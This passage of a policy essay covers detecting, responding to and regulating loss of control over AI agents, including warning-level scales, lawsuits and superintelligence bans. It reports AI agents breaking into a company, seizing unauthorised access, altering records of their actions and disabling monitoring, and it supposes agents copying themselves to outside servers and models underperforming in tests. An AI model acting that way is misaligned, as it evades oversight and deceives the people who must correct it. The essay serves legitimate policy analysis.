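They also point out that only a few cloud companies run the leading models, so an escaped agent that depends on one of them has to contact a cloud company every time it reasons. Those companies could notice unusual traffic, although an agent running on its own computers would avoid this check. Bollinger and colleagues accept that public sources alone can't reveal a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents planned their attack on a service inside the company, where no outsider could have read their messages.

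Once officials have evidence, they need a way to judge how serious it is. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, adapt a method that US intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War to spot preparations for an attack. Analysts first list the behaviours to watch for, then record documented cases of each. The list for AI, from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, has seven warning signs:

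- scheming, which means secretly pursuing other goals while appearing aligned
- manipulating vulnerable people or exploiting weak oversight
- deceiving people
- avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement
- acquiring resources without authorisation
- competently pursuing the wrong goal in new situations
- drifting gradually out of alignment after release

The number and spread of these signs determine the warning level.

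| Level | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No warning signs in research, testing or real use |
| 1, low | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies finding the same sign |
| 3, high | Consistent patterns across real deployments, or two or more signs in one system |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, deliberate concealment and measurable harm; or systems that operate on their own and undermine safety measures |
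| 5, emergency | Controls have failed, corrections don't work, and harm is occurring on a large scale |

The July attack is hard to place on this scale. It began in a controlled test, which suggests a low level, but the agents broke into a real company, gained access nobody had given them and altered records of their own actions, which suggests level 4. Officials would need to settle such questions before using the scale to trigger an emergency plan. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, who wrote before July, don't state the current level. They warn that by level 4 the systems may already be in wide use.

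After the summer's incidents, developers moved quickly to contain their agents more tightly. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that the ability to detect a loss of control still hasn't kept up with what AI can do.

### Responding to an incident

Somani and colleagues want governments and developers to agree on what counts as a loss of control, set and rehearse rules for raising the alarm, and prepare ways to contain a system quickly. Much of this is missing, as a hypothetical incident shows. Suppose an AI agent at a Californian developer copies itself onto rented servers in Germany and in a country that rarely cooperates with the United States.

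| Time | What has to happen | What exists today |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 1 | Someone notices the copies | The developer's own monitoring, and perhaps the cloud companies' |
| Hour 3 | The developer tells the government | California requires a report within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, and otherwise within 15 days |
| Hour 6 | Officials decide whether this is an emergency | No agreed threshold |
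| Hour 8 | Someone shuts down the original agent | The developer can do it, and a court could order it, but Congress has given no federal official a specific power to do so |
| Hour 10 | Someone stops the copy in Germany | The cloud company can close the account, and German authorities can seize a server if they have legal grounds |
| Hour 24 | Someone stops the copy in the other country | The United States can ask that country's government or the cloud company for help |

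The quickest remedy is often for a cloud company to enforce its contract. It can close a customer's account within minutes for breaking its terms, while a government may need a judge's approval to act. Governments should therefore know whom to call at each large cloud company at any hour, and have a way to prove that the call is genuine.

The European Commission has clearer legal power than US officials. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model on the EU market, and to fine any developer that refuses. This power may not cover a model the developer has only used internally. In the United States, existing law could help with copies of a model on other people's computers. In 2021 a court allowed the FBI to remove malicious code from hundreds of private servers before telling their owners. CNAS (2025), a Washington think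 tank, concluded that the federal government's AI Action Plan left open questions about who has the authority to do what.

A threshold agreed in advance would save time. US stock exchanges pause trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, so nobody has to debate whether to pause while prices are falling. A similar rule for AI could isolate any agent that starts copying itself to outside servers and let people investigate afterwards. An automatic pause makes sense for a research agent, since a false alarm wastes a few hours of work. It would be dangerous for a model that hospitals are using, so a person should decide whether to shut that model down, and there should be a plan for keeping the hospitals running.

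RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* lists agreeing on escalation thresholds in advance as one of the participants' priorities. The participants also considered whether to share intelligence only with trusted allies or more widely, including with potential adversaries. In the imaginary incident, a warning would help the uncooperative country protect its networks. But it would also reveal to that country's government that a valuable American model was running on a server within its reach, and the government might prefer to keep the model.

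RAND has also run exercises in which participants play senior officials advising a US president during an AI crisis. Chatham House, a London think tank, recommends drafting commitments for particular kinds of crisis in advance, so that countries can act quickly without waiting for a comprehensive treaty. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

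### Taking developers to court

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. The state says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes the two general legal theories behind the case. The first rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state says OpenAI misled the public about safety. It alleges that the company told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. The second theory is public nuisance, which means interfering with a right that a community shares. California courts have used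 it to make paint manufacturers pay to deal with lead paint in homes.

The nuisance claim would be useful for near misses, because a court can order a company to remove a danger before it injures anyone. But the state has to show that OpenAI's testing threatens the public, not just the company it attacked. The claim about misleading statements looks easier to prove, since a court can compare what OpenAI said with what it knew.

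The state wants court orders changing OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from those practices, and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties would total at most $400,000, and the orders might matter more. If it instead counted each of 10 million misled users as a violation, the penalties could total $50 billion.

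OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out one company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the detailed reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The fact that other labs face the same problem is a fair argument for rules covering the whole industry, but it doesn't answer the allegation that OpenAI misled people about its own safety.

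Bonta's complaint also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. If such disclosures become evidence against the companies that make them, lawyers will advise companies to disclose less. Aviation has partly solved this problem by letting US pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake to a confidential system usually avoid a penalty, though the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. A similar rule for AI could protect prompt reports of incidents while leaving companies liable for hiding incidents.

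The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects US consumers, is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

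The FTC is using its power over unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes consumers substantial harm that they can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. A model used only inside a company doesn't fit either test well, unless the company has made public promises about how it handles such models. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices, so cases often end in a settlement that binds the company's future conduct.

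### Banning dangerous systems

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has set safety rules. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that several employees of leading AI companies support the bill, but that it is unlikely to pass Congress.

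*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, proposes up to 20 years in prison for people who break the bans and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. It compares the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The new department would monitor leading systems throughout their development and use, and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands.

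There are alternatives to the bill. The campaign group ControlAI, which published *Superintelligent AI*, wants a worldwide prohibition and has support from more than 125 British lawmakers. Chinese and Western scientists proposed international red lines, or limits that no AI system should cross, at a meeting in Beijing in 2024. In September 2025, Nobel laureates and others urged governments to agree on binding red lines by the end of 2026, but governments have not done so.

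| Proposal | What it would ban | Main difficulty with the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar's main ban | AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, could easily be modified to do so, or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity | Some people would say today's models already meet the first test |
| The same bill's "precursor" rule | AI with any of six traits that "could lead to" superintelligence, including the ability to automate AI research | It probably covers models already in use |
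| Casar's narrower proposal | AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI, until people have better control | Ordinary programming help shades into self-improvement |
| ControlAI | AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation | Nobody can be sure a system meets it until the system exists |
| Beijing red lines, one example | AI that can copy or improve itself without people's approval and help | A model could hide the ability during tests |

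The precursor rule has drawn the sharpest criticism. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of the traits. The traits also include hacking into computers, and the sponsors said in their own press release that today's models can do this and can automate research. The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

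This objection is right about the wording. Sponsors could answer that a ban has to take effect before superintelligence arrives, so it must cover earlier systems. If so, they should say openly that they want to ban some current models, and give companies a way to remove the trait or prove it is under control. A licence that depends on specific safeguards would do this better than a prison sentence for owning a system that "could lead to" a more dangerous one.

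Casar told a podcast that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement should be a priority for the next Congress and might win Republican votes. Such a bill would at least target the process that could leave people too little time to correct mistakes. Reason notes that the existing bill uses the term once, without defining it. AI already writes most of the code at leading developers, so a ban on AI-written code would stop nearly all their work. A workable definition might depend instead on who decides what to change in the next model.

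#### How would anyone check?

An international ban needs a way to catch countries that cheat. Computing power is the easiest thing to check, because training a leading model takes large data centres that use specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. According to UN News' *‘The science is here’*, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, so an agreement between them could cover 90% of it.

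Inspectors who count chips still wouldn't know what the chips are doing, since the same machines can serve customers or train a forbidden model. They would need access to records of what the chips were used for, and governments would worry about spies reading those records. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power a given ability requires, so a limit on it that works this year may be too loose in three years. Testing the models directly avoids this problem, but it works less well if a model detects the test and performs below its ability.

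#### China and the lost benefits

A ban in one country could let another take the lead. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) puts openly available models about 3 to 12 months behind the leading ones. Many of the best open models come from Chinese companies. If those companies kept up their pace while American developers stopped, some could catch up within about a year. But they might also slow down, because they learn from American models and use American chips.

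Sanders and Casar's bill tries to address this problem by making it US policy to seek international agreements, coordinate with allies and use export controls to stop anyone from building superintelligence. This answers the objection only if China agrees or the controls work. Supporters of a ban can also argue that no country would gain from building superintelligence first if it would escape everyone's control. That argument persuades a government only if it believes the danger is real and that its rival believes so too.

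A ban would also lead to deaths if it delayed useful medicine. UN News lists earlier detection of breast cancer and faster vaccine development among AI's achievements. Some of this work needs only specialised systems, which a ban on broadly capable AI could still allow. AI research assistants that work across many fields are harder to exempt, because the breadth that makes them useful also brings them within the ban. How much delay is acceptable depends largely on how likely a serious loss of control is, and estimates differ enormously.

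### Working with other countries

The United Nations now has a scientific panel on AI, with 40 members from every region who serve independently of their governments. The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and governments discussed it in Geneva the following week. The panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and it found evidence that some already don't. It also found that people lack reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems. The panel identified a dilemma for policymakers, who may miss their chance to act if they wait for conclusive evidence (United Nations, 2026).

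The panel can give countries a shared account of the evidence, but it can't make them do anything. Its first full report is due in 2027, which is a long wait in such a fast-moving field. The July attack happened within weeks of the preliminary report.

The *Singapore Consensus* comes from more than 100 contributors in 13 countries, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and China's Tsinghua University. They met in May 2026 and agreed on research priorities, including tests that still work when models recognise that they are being tested, and ways to verify oversight that developers leave to other AI systems. Casper and Mindermann say that research on managing risks is often in everyone's interest, even among rivals, except where it touches sensitive commercial secrets.

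The *Consensus* also states that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that companies need stronger incentives to use them. It is not a policy document, so it does not create those incentives.

China has said publicly that it takes loss of control seriously. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as areas that need monitoring and prevention. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from September 2025, makes preventing loss of control one of its guiding principles.

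These statements weaken the claim that Beijing would never discuss the subject, but they don't commit China to slowing its companies down or to warning other countries about an incident. A modest first step would be a hotline for AI incidents, which wouldn't require either country to reveal how its models work. It would have helped in the imaginary case above, but only if both sides had decided beforehand what they were willing to share.

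### The political dispute

The Trump administration wants to prepare for superintelligence without regulating it heavily. On 4 October, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they don't leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). Later that month he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

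There is a reasonable case for this position. Rules written now could lock in the wrong safeguards, protect large companies from smaller competitors, and slow American developers while foreign developers continue. A task force can also gather intelligence without new laws. But if it discovered that a company had lost control of a model, it would still need someone with the authority to act.

Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence think any regulation would come too late. ControlAI says that no method exists to contain or control a superintelligent system, so the only safe course is for nobody to build one. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, told Cappelletti's news agency that the current path will most likely end in an existential catastrophe. If that is right, the harm from a ban would be small by comparison. The argument is much weaker for anyone who expects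 developers to find workable controls or superintelligence to take decades.

Others would put most of the effort into resilience, or making society better able to withstand failures. Kapoor and colleagues, who see AI as a normal technology, call it the most neglected defence. Casper and Mindermann report that the *Singapore Consensus* added resilience as a fourth area of research this year because the growing number of incidents shows that prevention alone isn't enough. Resilience measures include fixing software flaws faster, reporting incidents, and screening orders for synthetic DNA so that nobody can easily make a dangerous virus.

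Resilience protects against more than AI, since a hospital that can work for a week without its computers is safer whether the cause is a rogue agent, a criminal or a flood. Governments can also fund it without defining superintelligence or getting China's agreement. But it offers little protection against a system that could defeat every defence at once, the case that most worries supporters of a ban.

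### Governments' own use of AI

Governments also use AI themselves, and citizens usually can't switch to another provider when it goes wrong. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme showed this with much simpler technology. From 2015 it compared welfare payments with people's average incomes and automatically demanded money back. The averages often didn't match what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people before it abandoned the method. Officials could have switched the program off at any time, but they continued for years despite complaints and legal doubts.

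Bollinger and colleagues worry about a similar problem, in which an institution properly installs an AI agent but the agent goes beyond what anyone intended, while staff check its work less and gradually let it make more of the decisions. Today's systems already have the abilities this requires. To notice it, an inspector has to watch the staff as well as the agent, for example by checking how often they reject its advice. Budgets and procurement records can also show that a department is becoming dependent on the agent, if spending on it rises as the number of caseworkers falls.

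The risk is greater where institutions are weak. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues imagine a system that distributes humanitarian aid and learns to favour fast deliveries. It could neglect people in remote areas for a long time if nobody independently checks who receives food.

In April 2025, the White House budget office told US federal agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, provide human oversight, and stop using systems that don't meet its minimum standards. The rules don't cover national security systems. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires autonomous weapons to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each shot. In November 2024, the US and Chinese presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

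A stop button is harder to design for a weapon than for an office agent, because an enemy may jam the stop signal or learn to send it. Some limits therefore have to work without communication. An army can program a drone to stay within a certain area and to land after 30 minutes unless it receives a new, authenticated order. Similarly, a benefits office needs enough trained caseworkers to decide urgent claims by hand, and a rule that nobody loses a payment because the system is off.
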